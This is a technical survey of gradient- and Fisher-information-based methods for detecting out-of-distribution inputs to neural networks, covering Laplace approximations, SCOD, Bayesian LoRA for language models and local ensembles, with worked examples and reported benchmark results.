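# Gradient-subspace and Fisher-information methods for detecting novel inputs

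## Novel inputs, parameter gradients and the Fisher matrix

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising novel inputs, which are unlike those in a model's training data. Inputs that resemble the training data are called familiar. A neural network trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle will also put a picture of a house number, or random static, into one of those ten classes, because its output layer has no other classes. A detector runs alongside the network and scores each input, so that a system can refuse to act or call a person when the score is high. Gradient-subspace and Fisher-information methods compute the score from derivatives. They measure how the output for the new input would change if the network's weights changed slightly, and compare this with the same measurement on the training data.

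The obvious alternative to these methods is to use the network's confidence, the largest probability it gives to any class. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, measured it for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Mean confidence fell only modestly on novel inputs, from 98% on held-out CIFAR-10 photographs to 84% on house numbers and 87% on uniform noise.

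*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that confidence must sometimes fail to reveal novel inputs in a large family of networks, those built from ReLU units. These units pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function (plus a constant) in each. Multiplying almost any input by a large enough number moves it into a region that extends to infinity. As the multiplier increases further, the class scores grow at different rates, and the probability of the leading class tends to 1. Rescaling the outputs afterwards does not prevent this. The theorem requires unbounded inputs, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have limits.

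A gradient can carry information that the output lacks. Take a linear model with three weights, f(x) = w1 x1 + w2 x2 + w3 x3, fitted to two training inputs, (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). The third feature is zero in both, so the training data do not constrain w3. The derivative of f with respect to the weights is the input itself, so at a new input (1, 0, 2) the derivative is (1, 0, 2). Its last entry shows that the prediction depends heavily on the unconstrained weight w3, which cannot be seen from the value of f(x) alone.

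### Novelty, noise and epistemic uncertainty

Novelty is a relation between an input and a training set, whereas epistemic uncertainty is the part of a prediction's uncertainty that comes from a lack of training data and that more data could remove. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, traces it to random labels and overlapping classes. For example, a pen stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7 stays ambiguous however many digits one collects. If one knew the exact label probabilities for that stroke, no epistemic uncertainty would remain there, but one still couldn't be sure of the label.

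Whether uncertainty counts as noise or missing knowledge depends on what the model could in principle take into account. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss. Most people treat the outcome as pure chance, but it becomes a matter of missing knowledge once the model includes the coin's physical state.

Novelty and epistemic uncertainty are different properties, though work on detection often treats them as the same. Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, offer their score as a measure of either. In the linear model above, the input (30, 10, 0) lies ten times farther out than anything in the training set, yet the training data determine its prediction exactly if the labels are free of noise. Definitions of epistemic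 uncertainty also vary. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, found papers defining it by three different quantities: the density of the data, information gain and variance. They show that the most popular of these, the information a label would give about the weights, can be a bad estimate of how much unlimited data would reduce the uncertainty of a prediction. A score may therefore separate novel inputs from familiar ones very well without measuring epistemic uncertainty.

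### The gradient of one input

For a network with p weights, the prediction gradient g(x) is the vector of p derivatives of the output at x with respect to the weights, evaluated at their trained values. Computing it doesn't require a label. A classifier with t classes has t outputs, the raw class scores or logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The gradients of these logits form the rows of the Jacobian J(x), a matrix with t rows and p columns.

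The loss gradient is instead the derivative of the training loss at x, and it needs a label y. The chain rule connects it to the Jacobian:

loss gradient = J(x)^T (derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs).

The loss gradient for a training input is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows for that input. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, uses this to replace the t rows per training input with one. Weight changes perpendicular to all the Jacobian rows leave every training prediction unchanged to first order, but if they are perpendicular only to the loss gradients, they can change the predictions while leaving every training loss unchanged to first order.

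A new input comes without a label, so a method that uses loss gradients must supply a stand-in. Two methods that both score inputs by the size of the loss gradient can rank the same inputs in opposite orders if they use different stand-ins. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient weights each class's row by the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is the label. If the stand-in is the class the network predicts, and its predicted probability is 0.999, then no weight exceeds 0.001 in size and the gradient is close to zero. If the label is instead spread evenly over ten classes, the same prediction produces a large gradient.

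The gradient can be taken with respect to all the weights or only some, such as those in the last layer. There, the derivative of a logit with respect to its own weights is the vector of features that feeds the layer, so a method restricted to that layer is effectively using those features. Using all the weights keeps more information but takes far more memory. Storing k directions for a network with p weights takes k times p numbers, which is over a billion for 100 directions in ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights.

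### The Hessian and its three relatives

Comparing a new gradient with the training gradients requires a summary of the training gradients, usually a p × p matrix. Four such matrices appear in this literature, and authors often confuse them. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) gives the clearest account.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It describes curvature: near a minimum, a small weight change d raises the loss by about ½ d^T (Hessian) d. The Gauss-Newton matrix G keeps only the part of the Hessian that comes from first derivatives of the network,

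G = sum over training inputs of J(x)^T H(x) J(x),

where H(x) is the curvature of the loss in the t outputs, a small matrix with t rows and columns. It leaves out the curvature of the network itself.

To compute the Fisher matrix F, one draws a label from the model's own predicted distribution at each training input, takes the gradient of that label's log-probability and multiplies it by its own transpose. F is the average of these products over labels and inputs. It measures how far a weight change moves the predicted distribution. A small change d moves the predictions on the training inputs by an average of ½ d^T F d in Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. (Sharma and colleagues drop the ½, which does not affect any ranking.) The empirical Fisher uses the recorded training labels instead of labels drawn from the model.

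For a model with one output and squared-error loss, with r for the prediction minus the target, the four are easy to compare:

| Matrix | Labels required | Value for squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian | recorded | Σ g g^T + Σ r (second derivatives of f) |
| Gauss-Newton | none | Σ g g^T |
| Fisher, summed over inputs | drawn from the model | Σ g g^T |
| Empirical Fisher | recorded | Σ r² g g^T |

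The summed Fisher equals the Gauss-Newton matrix for squared error and for cross-entropy on logits, because H(x) does not depend on the label for either loss. The Hessian equals both matrices if the network is linear in its weights or fits every training target perfectly, and Kunstner and colleagues prove a bound on the gap that shrinks with the residual errors. Outside those cases the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, which the other three matrices never have, and a matrix with negative eigenvalues cannot be used directly to measure distance or variance. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) reports very large negative eigenvalues for OpenAI's open-weight language model with 120 billion parameters.

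Unlike the true Fisher, the empirical Fisher multiplies each training input's contribution by the squared error there, so the inputs that the model fits best count least, and on perfectly fitted data the whole matrix is zero. In the three-weight model, if training stops when the error is 0.1 at (3, 1, 0) and zero at (1, 3, 0), the second input contributes nothing to the empirical Fisher. A novelty detector that uses this matrix could then flag the second input as novel, even though the model fits it perfectly. The empirical Fisher approaches the true Fisher only if the model can represent the real label distribution and has enough data to learn it, which Kunstner and colleagues think unlikely for large networks. It also takes as much computation as an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher, which needs only one label per input drawn from the model.

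The term "empirical Fisher" has several meanings. In machine learning, it usually means a matrix computed with observed labels, but some statisticians use it for a Fisher matrix computed on observed inputs. *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024) uses it for the Gauss-Newton matrix. The paper's formula is the Gauss-Newton one, so its method avoids the defect.

### Directions in weight space

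An eigenvector of G is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature along that direction. For the three-weight model, G has eigenvalue 16 along (1, 1, 0), 4 along (1, −1, 0) and 0 along (0, 0, 1). A step along (1, 1, 0) therefore changes the training predictions a lot, while a step along (0, 0, 1) leaves them unchanged.

In trained networks the eigenvalues are very unequal. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports that eight of the largest Hessian eigenvalues of a ten-class classifier range from 828.6 down to 20.5, while the median of the remaining bulk is 0.0134. A step along the steepest direction therefore raises the loss about 62,000 times as much as an equal step along a typical one. Miani and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix fall roughly exponentially. Because the eigenvalues are so unequal, a few dozen or a few hundred dimensions may be enough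 to summarise millions.

Part of the flatness arises because there can be fewer equations than weights. To leave all the training outputs unchanged to first order, a weight change d must satisfy J(x) d = 0 at every training input. With n inputs and t outputs, that makes nt linear equations in p unknowns, so the data constrain at most nt directions and leave at least p − nt free. Equivalently, G is a sum of n matrices of rank at most t, so its rank is at most nt. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, which give 500,000 equations, while ResNet-18 has 11 million weights, so more than ten million directions stay free.

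Counting does not explain all of the near-zero eigenvalues, however. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, points out that they persist when training examples far outnumber weights, where the bound is uninformative, and even in the expected loss, which corresponds to unlimited data. Arjevani attributes them to symmetry, because the trained network lies close to a highly symmetric configuration whose Hessian has many eigenvalues of exactly zero. More data of the same kind would therefore not constrain every flat direction. Moving the weights along some flat directions changes no prediction on any input, and these directions do not harm a detector because no input's gradient has a component along them. Other directions may be flat on the training distribution but still change the prediction on a novel input.

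The gradient subspace is the span of a few directions, usually the top k eigenvectors, that capture most of the training gradients. Put these directions, at unit length and mutually perpendicular, into the columns of a matrix U. The projection of a new gradient onto the subspace is U U^T g(x), and the residual is what is left over, g(x) − U U^T g(x). By Pythagoras,

‖residual‖² = ‖g(x)‖² − ‖U^T g(x)‖²,

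so a program needs only U and the new gradient, never the full p-by-p matrix. With several outputs, one adds up the squared residuals of the Jacobian's rows.

For the input (1, 0, 2) and the two constrained directions of the small model, the projection is (1, 0, 0) and the residual is (0, 0, 2), which accounts for 4 of the input's 5 units of squared length. Both training inputs have a residual of zero. If we keep only the steepest direction, (1, 1, 0), the new input's squared residual rises to 4.5, but the training input (3, 1, 0) now has a squared residual of 2 out of 10. Every real method makes this compromise because keeping all nt directions is impractical. Sharma and colleagues observe that discarding directions can only raise their score, and they regard a score that is too high as the safer error.

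### How to grade a detector

Most papers report two figures, AUROC and FPR95. Suppose a detector gives 20 familiar inputs the whole-number scores 1 to 20, with higher scores meaning more novel, and gives four novel inputs 12.5, 18.5, 25 and 30. AUROC is the probability that a random novel input scores above a random familiar one. The four novel inputs score above 12, 18, 20 and 20 familiar ones, or 70 of the 80 possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.875. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. FPR95 is the share of novel inputs the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Here that threshold accepts the 19 familiar inputs with scores up to 19 and two of the four novel ones, so FPR95 is 50%.

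The same detector thus looks good by one measure and poor by the other. AUROC averages over all thresholds, while FPR95 describes a single threshold that a working system might use. Plain confidence does badly on FPR95. For a ResNet-50 classifier trained on the large ImageNet collection, Tang and colleagues found an FPR95 between 53% and 72% on five sets of novel images.

### Five readings of a gradient score

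Researchers disagree about what these scores mean. In the Bayesian interpretation, the score is the variance of the prediction under a posterior distribution over the weights, which the Laplace approximation makes computable. Others treat the score as a sign that the training data don't determine the prediction, so networks that fit the data equally well would make different predictions for the new input. An interpretation specific to classifiers is that the gradients of each known class tend to point in certain directions, and a novel input's gradient doesn't match any of these patterns. For generative models, which assign a probability to the input itself, the score shows whether the gradient has an unusual size after scaling by the Fisher matrix. In the interpretation based on influence functions, the score estimates how much the model or its prediction would change if the new input were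 added to the training set.

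## Uncertainty from a Laplace approximation to the weights

Training produces one set of weights, but many others would fit the data about as well. The Bayesian interpretation of a gradient score assigns a probability to every possible set of weights, and a prediction is uncertain if it varies among the probable sets. These probabilities form the posterior distribution, which combines a prior belief about the weights with the evidence in the training data. Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible for a large network. *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) uses an approximation to the posterior to put error bars on a network's weights and output.

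### From the log posterior to a variance

By Bayes' rule, the log posterior equals the log-likelihood of the training data plus the log of the prior, up to a constant. The usual prior is a Gaussian centred on zero that gives every weight a variance of 1/α. The number α is the prior precision, and a large α expresses a belief that the weights are small. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, as it is for cross-entropy, then minimising the summed loss plus a penalty of (α/2)‖w‖² leads to the peak of the log posterior, w*. The first derivatives are zero at the peak, so a second-order Taylor expansion has only a constant and a quadratic term:

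log posterior(w) ≈ constant − ½ (w − w*)^T (Hessian + αI) (w − w*).

The logarithm of a Gaussian density has exactly this form. The Laplace approximation therefore replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on w*, whose covariance is the inverse of the matrix in the middle. Because the Hessian of a real network can have negative eigenvalues, most methods substitute the Gauss-Newton matrix G, so that the covariance is

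Σ = (G + αI)^-1.

The next step is to turn uncertainty about the weights into uncertainty about a prediction. Near w*, the network's output is roughly linear in the weights, f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w*) + g(x)^T (w − w*). A linear function of a Gaussian vector is itself Gaussian, and its variance is

variance(x) = g(x)^T (G + αI)^-1 g(x).

This is the linearised Laplace variance. With several outputs, J(x) replaces g(x)^T, and J(x) Σ J(x)^T is a small covariance matrix for the logits.

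One could instead draw random weights from the Gaussian and run the original network with each draw. *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (2026) gives the standard reason for preferring the linear version, which is that with G in place of the Hessian, the Gaussian is the posterior of the linearised model, so predictions should come from that model too. Sampling can also shift the average prediction away from the trained network's prediction, whereas linearising keeps it fixed. However, *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the linear approximation can be poor for inputs far from the training data. This is a serious disadvantage for novelty detection, which aims to find those inputs.

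To see why the variance is large where training gradients are absent, it helps to split it up by the eigenvectors u_j of G, with eigenvalues γ_j:

variance(x) = Σ_j (u_j^T g(x))² / (γ_j + α).

The numerator measures how much the prediction at x depends on the weights' position along u_j. The denominator measures how tightly the data and the prior constrain that position. If many training gradients had a large component along u_j, moving the weights that way would have made the training predictions worse, so γ_j is large and the term is small. If no training gradient had any component along u_j, γ_j is zero, and the weights remain as uncertain in that direction as they were before training.

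In the three-weight model, G has eigenvalues 16, 4 and 0. With α and the noise variance both set to 1, the variance at the new input (1, 0, 2) is 0.5/17 + 0.5/5 + 4/1, or about 4.13, hardly less than its value of 5 before training. At the training input (3, 1, 0), the variance has fallen from 10 to 0.87. Data can only add to the precision, so the variance never exceeds its value under the prior, ‖g(x)‖²/α. *laplax* (2025), a paper about a software library for Laplace approximations, uses this limit to decide how many directions to keep when small eigenvalues make the calculation unstable.

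### The case for the Bayesian interpretation

The formula behaves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should, because the variance at an input depends on how relevant the training data are to it, not only on their quantity. If we collect a second copy of the same two training inputs, with fresh labels, the variance at (3, 1, 0) falls from 0.87 to 0.46. The variance at (1, 0, 2) falls only from 4.13 to 4.07, because the new data still contain no information about the third weight. Adding the single input (0, 0, 1) to the original two would instead cut the variance at (1, 0, 2) to 2.13. Computing the variance does not require a label for the input being tested.

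Projecting gradients onto a subspace requires choosing the subspace's dimension, whereas the posterior gives every direction a weight, 1/(γ_j + α), that follows from the model and the prior. The variance is exact for a model that is linear in its weights, with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. One can choose α from the training data alone by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior distribution of the weights.

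But the ranking of inputs by variance can depend on α. With α = 1, the variance is 4.13 at (1, 0, 2) and 87 at (30, 10, 0), which points in the same direction as a training input but is ten times as far from the origin. The second variance is larger because the effect of any error in the well-constrained weights grows with the size of the input. With α = 0.01, the variances are about 400 and 100, so the order is reversed. A Bayesian can reply that this is correct, since the uncertainty in an unconstrained weight depends on how large we assume it might be. But someone who only wants to rank inputs by novelty still has to choose α.

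Computing the variance also requires an approximation to G, because G would have more than 10^14 entries for ResNet-18. The most common approximation is Kronecker-factored Laplace, which Ritter, Botev and Barber introduced in 2018. For a single input, the loss gradient for a layer's weight matrix is the outer product of the layer's input, a, and the gradient at the layer's output, b. The layer's block of the Fisher matrix is an average of (a a^T) ⊗ (b b^T), where ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole other matrix. Kronecker-factored Laplace averages a a^T and b b^T separately and treats different layers as independent. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a block of 10^12 entries with two matrices of a million entries each.

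### How SCOD works

Sketching Curvature for OoD Detection, or SCOD, is the 2021 method of Sharma and colleagues. It starts from the same posterior but keeps correlations between layers. It also doesn't average predictions over the posterior. Instead it measures how far the predicted distribution would move, on average, if one replaced the trained weights with a random draw from the posterior. A weight change d moves the prediction at x by about ½ d^T F_x d in Kullback-Leibler divergence, where F_x = J(x)^T H(x) J(x) is the Fisher matrix of that one input. Averaging over draws with covariance Σ gives

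score(x) = ½ Tr(F_x Σ),

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a network with one output and squared-error loss, F_x is g(x) g(x)^T, so the score is half the linearised Laplace variance. For a classifier it also depends on H(x), which shrinks as the softmax confidence approaches 1.

The formulas here use the standard constants, which differ from the printed ones by factors of two. Sharma and colleagues' preprint and the published paper both drop the ½. The preprint also gives the covariance as (2G + αI)^-1, which counts the training data twice and has the same effect on the ranking as halving α.

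The trace involves two enormous matrices, but both have low rank. F_x can be written as L L^T, where L has one column per output, and a program obtains L with one backward pass per column. The Woodbury identity, a formula for inverting a low-rank matrix plus a multiple of the identity, then gives

score(x) = (1/2α) [ ‖L‖² − Σ_j γ_j/(γ_j + α) ‖u_j^T L‖² ].

The first term in the brackets is the total squared size of the input's gradients. The sum subtracts the part that lies along directions familiar from training, with a weight near 1 for directions the data constrain tightly and near 0 for directions they barely constrain. For (1, 0, 2) in the small model, the bracket is 5 − 0.47 − 0.40 = 4.13, as before. If every kept eigenvalue is much larger than α, all the weights are close to 1 and the bracket is close to the squared residual, so the Bayesian calculation gives nearly the same result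 as the geometric one.

SCOD keeps only the k largest eigenvalues. Finding them takes the most computation, so it uses a sketch, a random linear compression that approximately preserves lengths and inner products. In one pass through the training set, the program computes L for each input, multiplies L L^T by one random matrix on the left and another on the right, and adds the results to running totals. Because the compression is linear, adding the sketches gives the sketch of the sum, so the program never stores G or the earlier gradients. At the end it recovers the top k eigenvectors from the totals.

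The sketch size T is the combined number of rows in the two random matrices. Memory grows as T times the number of weights, and the recommended minimum for T from the underlying theory is 6k + 4. The random matrices take little memory to store, since each consists of random sign flips, a cosine transform and a random choice of rows. For a network with 11 million weights, Sharma and colleagues used T = 46 and k = 7 and processed 30,000 images in under half an hour on a desktop graphics card.

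### SCOD's experiments

Three of the six test tasks are regressions. A small network rates red wines from their chemistry, with white wines as the novel inputs. Another estimates the angle of a rotated handwritten 2, and the novel inputs are other digits and 2s at other angles. The third, TaxiNet, estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a runway from wing-mounted camera images. Its training images show clear mornings in a flight simulator, and its novel inputs show clouds or a later time of day.

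The other three are classification tasks. Two use handwritten digits, one to tell 0 from 1 and the other to classify the digits 0 to 4. Both use the remaining digits and pictures of clothing as novel inputs. The last task uses five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with TinyImageNet photographs as novel inputs.

Sharma and colleagues compared SCOD with four other methods: Kronecker-factored Laplace; local ensembles, which use the flat directions of the Hessian; five networks trained from different random starting points; and the entropy of the network's output, which measures how evenly the network spreads probability over the classes. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

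| Task | SCOD, all layers | SCOD, last layers | Kronecker-factored Laplace | Local ensembles | Five networks | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.966 | 0.963 | 0.945 | 0.933 | 0.870 | 0.500 |
| Rotated digits | 0.909 | 0.952 | 0.779 | 0.677 | 0.788 | 0.500 |
| TaxiNet | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.842 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Two digits | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.972 | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
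| Five digits | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.965 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.920 | 0.919 | not tested | 0.922 |

SCOD helps most in regression. A network that outputs a single number gives no estimate of its uncertainty, so the output baseline assigns every input the same score and gets 0.5. On the classification tasks, where the output already contains information about uncertainty, SCOD's best version beats output entropy by at most 0.013.

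The Kronecker-factored column is weaker evidence than it looks. On all three classification tasks it comes within 0.002 of output entropy. According to the preprint, this baseline sampled weights and ran the full network, and its predictions on these tasks stayed accurate only under heavy regularisation, which shrinks the posterior towards the single trained network. This may explain the similar results, because the method then becomes little more than output entropy, though it takes 840 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, against 11 for the plain network. The comparison doesn't test what a Kronecker-factored approximation would achieve with the linearised variance.

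On CIFAR-10, the all-layers version of SCOD scored 0.908, below the 0.922 of output entropy, while a version restricted to the last 15% of the layers reached 0.932. Sharma and colleagues suggest that early layers compute generic features that suit any natural image, so their gradients carry little information about novelty. However, the two versions also differed in k, which could rise from 12 to 30 because restricting the layers freed memory.

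A follow-up test held the sketch fixed and varied only how much of the network was used. The best share depended on the novel data. For house numbers and TinyImageNet, it was between the final layer alone and the whole network. For the five CIFAR-10 classes left out of the sketch, the final layer alone did best, but those classes were in the network's original training data, so they were new only to the detector.

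Sharma and colleagues also varied k and T on the rotated digits. A higher k improved AUROC with diminishing returns, and T made little difference as long as k stayed below the recommended limit of (T − 4)/6. The prior precision also had little effect, except when it was very high. This fits the formula, since α affects the ranking only if it is comparable to the eigenvalues SCOD keeps. SCOD keeps only the largest ones to stay tractable, which also makes it less sensitive to the prior.

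In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave TaxiNet clear-weather images from the morning and afternoon, and counted an input as novel if the network's error on it exceeded a threshold. This test is closer to what an operator would want to know. SCOD separated the large errors from the small ones almost perfectly, about as well as the five networks and better than the other methods that work on an already trained network.

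### Linearised Laplace since SCOD

Later work has widely adopted the linearised variance but approximated it in conflicting ways. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) also computes the dominant eigenvectors of the curvature, but it does the opposite of SCOD by keeping the variance inside that subspace and discarding the variance outside it, where the posterior is as wide as the prior. The remaining variance describes how noise in the data affects well-constrained weights, but it would make a bad novelty detector. In the three-weight model, the novel input (1, 0, 2) would have a variance of 0.13, lower than the 0.87 for the training input (3, 1, 0).

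*Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) examines the other common shortcut, a posterior over only some of the weights. It compares each shortcut's predictions with those of the full linearised posterior. On YEAR, a regression dataset, two selection methods that the paper proposes quickly closed the gap in predicted standard deviation as they included more weights, while selecting the last weights in the network closed it much more slowly.

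That result seems to conflict with SCOD's on CIFAR-10. If a gradient score detects novel inputs because it is the posterior variance, a closer approximation to that variance should detect them better. Yet using only the last layers, which seems to be a poor approximation, improved detection. The larger k in the last-layers version may explain part of the improvement, and the two papers use different networks and data. Still, SCOD may work for reasons that have little to do with approximating a posterior.

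Findings also conflict on how much structure the approximation needs. *Uncertainty-driven Embedding Convolution* (2025) applied Laplace approximations to models that turn text into vectors. Kronecker factors did not measurably improve calibration over a diagonal matrix, which ignores all correlations between weights, and including up to six layers instead of one added almost nothing. Laplace approximations for fine-tuning language models have produced the opposite result.

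### Language models

A Laplace approximation over billions of weights is infeasible without drastic simplification, so most of this work restricts the posterior to a small set of added weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by freezing each original weight matrix W and learning a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For LLaMA2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, rank-8 corrections contain about 6 million. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) introduced Laplace-LoRA, which places a Kronecker-factored Laplace posterior over these corrections alone and uses the linearised model for predictions. One of the two Kronecker factors for each thin matrix would be as large as the original weight matrix, so they store a low-rank approximation of that factor.

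Yang and colleagues measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On Winogrande-small, a small set of commonsense questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 31.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and 2.1% with Laplace-LoRA. A diagonal approximation brought no consistent improvement. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out data, was competitive. When both methods could use held-out data, Laplace-LoRA had the smaller gap on Winogrande-small (7.8% against 12.8%), but temperature scaling did better on the harder ARC science questions (4.6% against 7.5%).

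They also tested models on subjects unlike the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on elementary science questions, the gap on law questions was 35.2% for the ordinary model and 24.7% for Laplace-LoRA. That is a clear improvement, but Laplace-LoRA's gap on elementary science questions was only 6.4%, so its predicted uncertainty evidently didn't grow enough to match the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar material.

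Better calibration does not imply better detection of novel inputs. AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks inputs. For questions with two possible answers, temperature scaling does not change how the model's confidence ranks them, so it can completely correct calibration without changing AUROC. Results like those of Yang and colleagues are therefore only indirect evidence about novelty detection.

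Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, did test the detection of novel inputs. They describe their method as competitive at this on RoBERTa-large, an older language model used for classifying text, a weaker claim than the improvement they report for calibration.

That paper is mainly about how to choose the prior precision. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues estimate it before fine-tuning. They compare the labels with the pretrained model's predictions and look at how errors on different examples correlate. If two examples have similar gradients, a single change to the weights would move both predictions the same way, so the correlation between their errors indicates how much the weights need to change to fit the data. On RoBERTa-large, this gave better calibration than choosing α by marginal likelihood, which weakens the argument that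 Bayesian methods can set the prior from their own evidence. The best precision also falls with the square root of the adapter's rank, so one estimate works for every rank.

The broadest comparison, *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to Laplace methods. It tested Laplace-LoRA against other Bayesian adapters and simple baselines on Qwen3 models. In one experiment, the researchers added noise to medical images until accuracy collapsed. Ordinary fine-tuned models kept giving wrong answers with low entropy, while Laplace-LoRA and the other Bayesian adapters became much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive. Across all the datasets, Laplace-LoRA was inconsistent. It did poorly when the model had to choose its own training examples, and the researchers suspect that a handful of examples gives a bad estimate of the curvature. This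 is a particular problem for the Bayesian argument, because accounting for uncertainty in the weights ought to help most on small datasets.

The two groups also report different memory demands for Laplace-LoRA because they measure different stages. Yang and colleagues report an overhead of 1% to 5% for building the Kronecker factors during fine-tuning, while Samplawski and colleagues describe the memory demands of making predictions as extreme. Laplace-LoRA has to backpropagate through the model for every new input because the linearised variance requires that input's Jacobian (*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models via Stochastic Variational Subspace*, 2025).

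Some recent methods don't use an adapter. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies Kronecker-factored curvature directly to a fixed diffusion language model. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses only the size of the gradient, without the curvature, but it is meant to predict whether answers are correct. Its epistemic score was close to chance on the TriviaQA benchmark.

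Restricting the posterior to an adapter also treats the pretrained weights as known exactly, so the variance leaves out any uncertainty from gaps in the pretraining data. An input can only count as novel relative to the fine-tuning set, which may contain a few thousand examples. Even when a Bayesian adapter separates novel text from familiar text, uncertainty about the weights may not be the main reason. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) split the uncertainty of a different kind of Bayesian adapter into epistemic uncertainty, which is about the weights, and aleatoric uncertainty. The model had learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and the novel inputs were film reviews and pairs of sentences that might be paraphrases. Epistemic uncertainty was higher on the novel text, but aleatoric uncertainty separated novel from familiar text more widely.

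## Predictions that the training data leave undetermined

Two points do not determine a parabola. If we fit y = a + bx + cx² to data at x = 0 and x = 1, we can add any multiple of x² − x without changing the curve's value at either point. Adding x² − x raises the prediction at x = 3 by 6 and lowers it at x = 0.5 by 0.25. Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, use a quadratic fitted to two points to illustrate a network with more weights than data.

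A prediction is undetermined, or underspecified, if models that fit the training data equally well disagree about it. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019) argue in *Detecting Underspecification with Local Ensembles* that such predictions are untrustworthy, and use the gradient to find them. Their method doesn't require a prior or a posterior, because it depends only on how well each model fits, not on how probable it is. The paper appeared at ICLR as *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*. A 2021 revision replaced "extrapolation" with "underspecification" and left the proof and the results unchanged.

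### Underspecification in practice

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem in whole training procedures in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. The models did equally well on held-out data, but in every application their results differed on tests designed to resemble real use.

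D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural failure, in which a model fits the training data best by learning the wrong behaviour. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink markings that surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink predicted the label, so any model that does as well as possible on such data has to use it, and retraining with another seed would not help. Disagreement between models can therefore reveal underspecification but not an error that all the well-fitting models share.

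The Rashomon set is the set of all models with nearly the best loss. Computing it exactly is generally infeasible for neural networks (*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, 2026), so researchers sample it instead. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) lists several ways to do this, including changing the random seed, training on resampled data, randomly dropping units and deliberately perturbing the weights. A local ensemble covers only the part of the set close to one trained network, but a formula can replace sampling there.

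### From flat directions to a score

A local ensemble is the set of models reached from the trained one by small weight changes that leave the training loss almost unchanged. Close to a minimum, steps along Hessian eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero barely affect the loss. Madras and colleagues treat the m eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues as steep and the rest as flat. The columns of U are the steep directions, and those of W are the flat ones. Since the eigenvectors are orthonormal, W W^T = I − U U^T.

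Now draw a random weight change with mean zero and covariance εI, where ε is a small number, and project it onto the flat directions. The result, d, has covariance ε W W^T. To first order it changes the prediction at x by g(x)^T d, and the variance of this change is

ε g(x)^T W W^T g(x) = ε ‖W^T g(x)‖².

Taking the square root gives

standard deviation = √ε ‖W^T g(x)‖ = √ε ‖g(x) − U U^T g(x)‖.

The last expression is √ε times the length of the residual. Since ε is the same for every input, it does not affect the ranking, and the residual's length can serve as the score.

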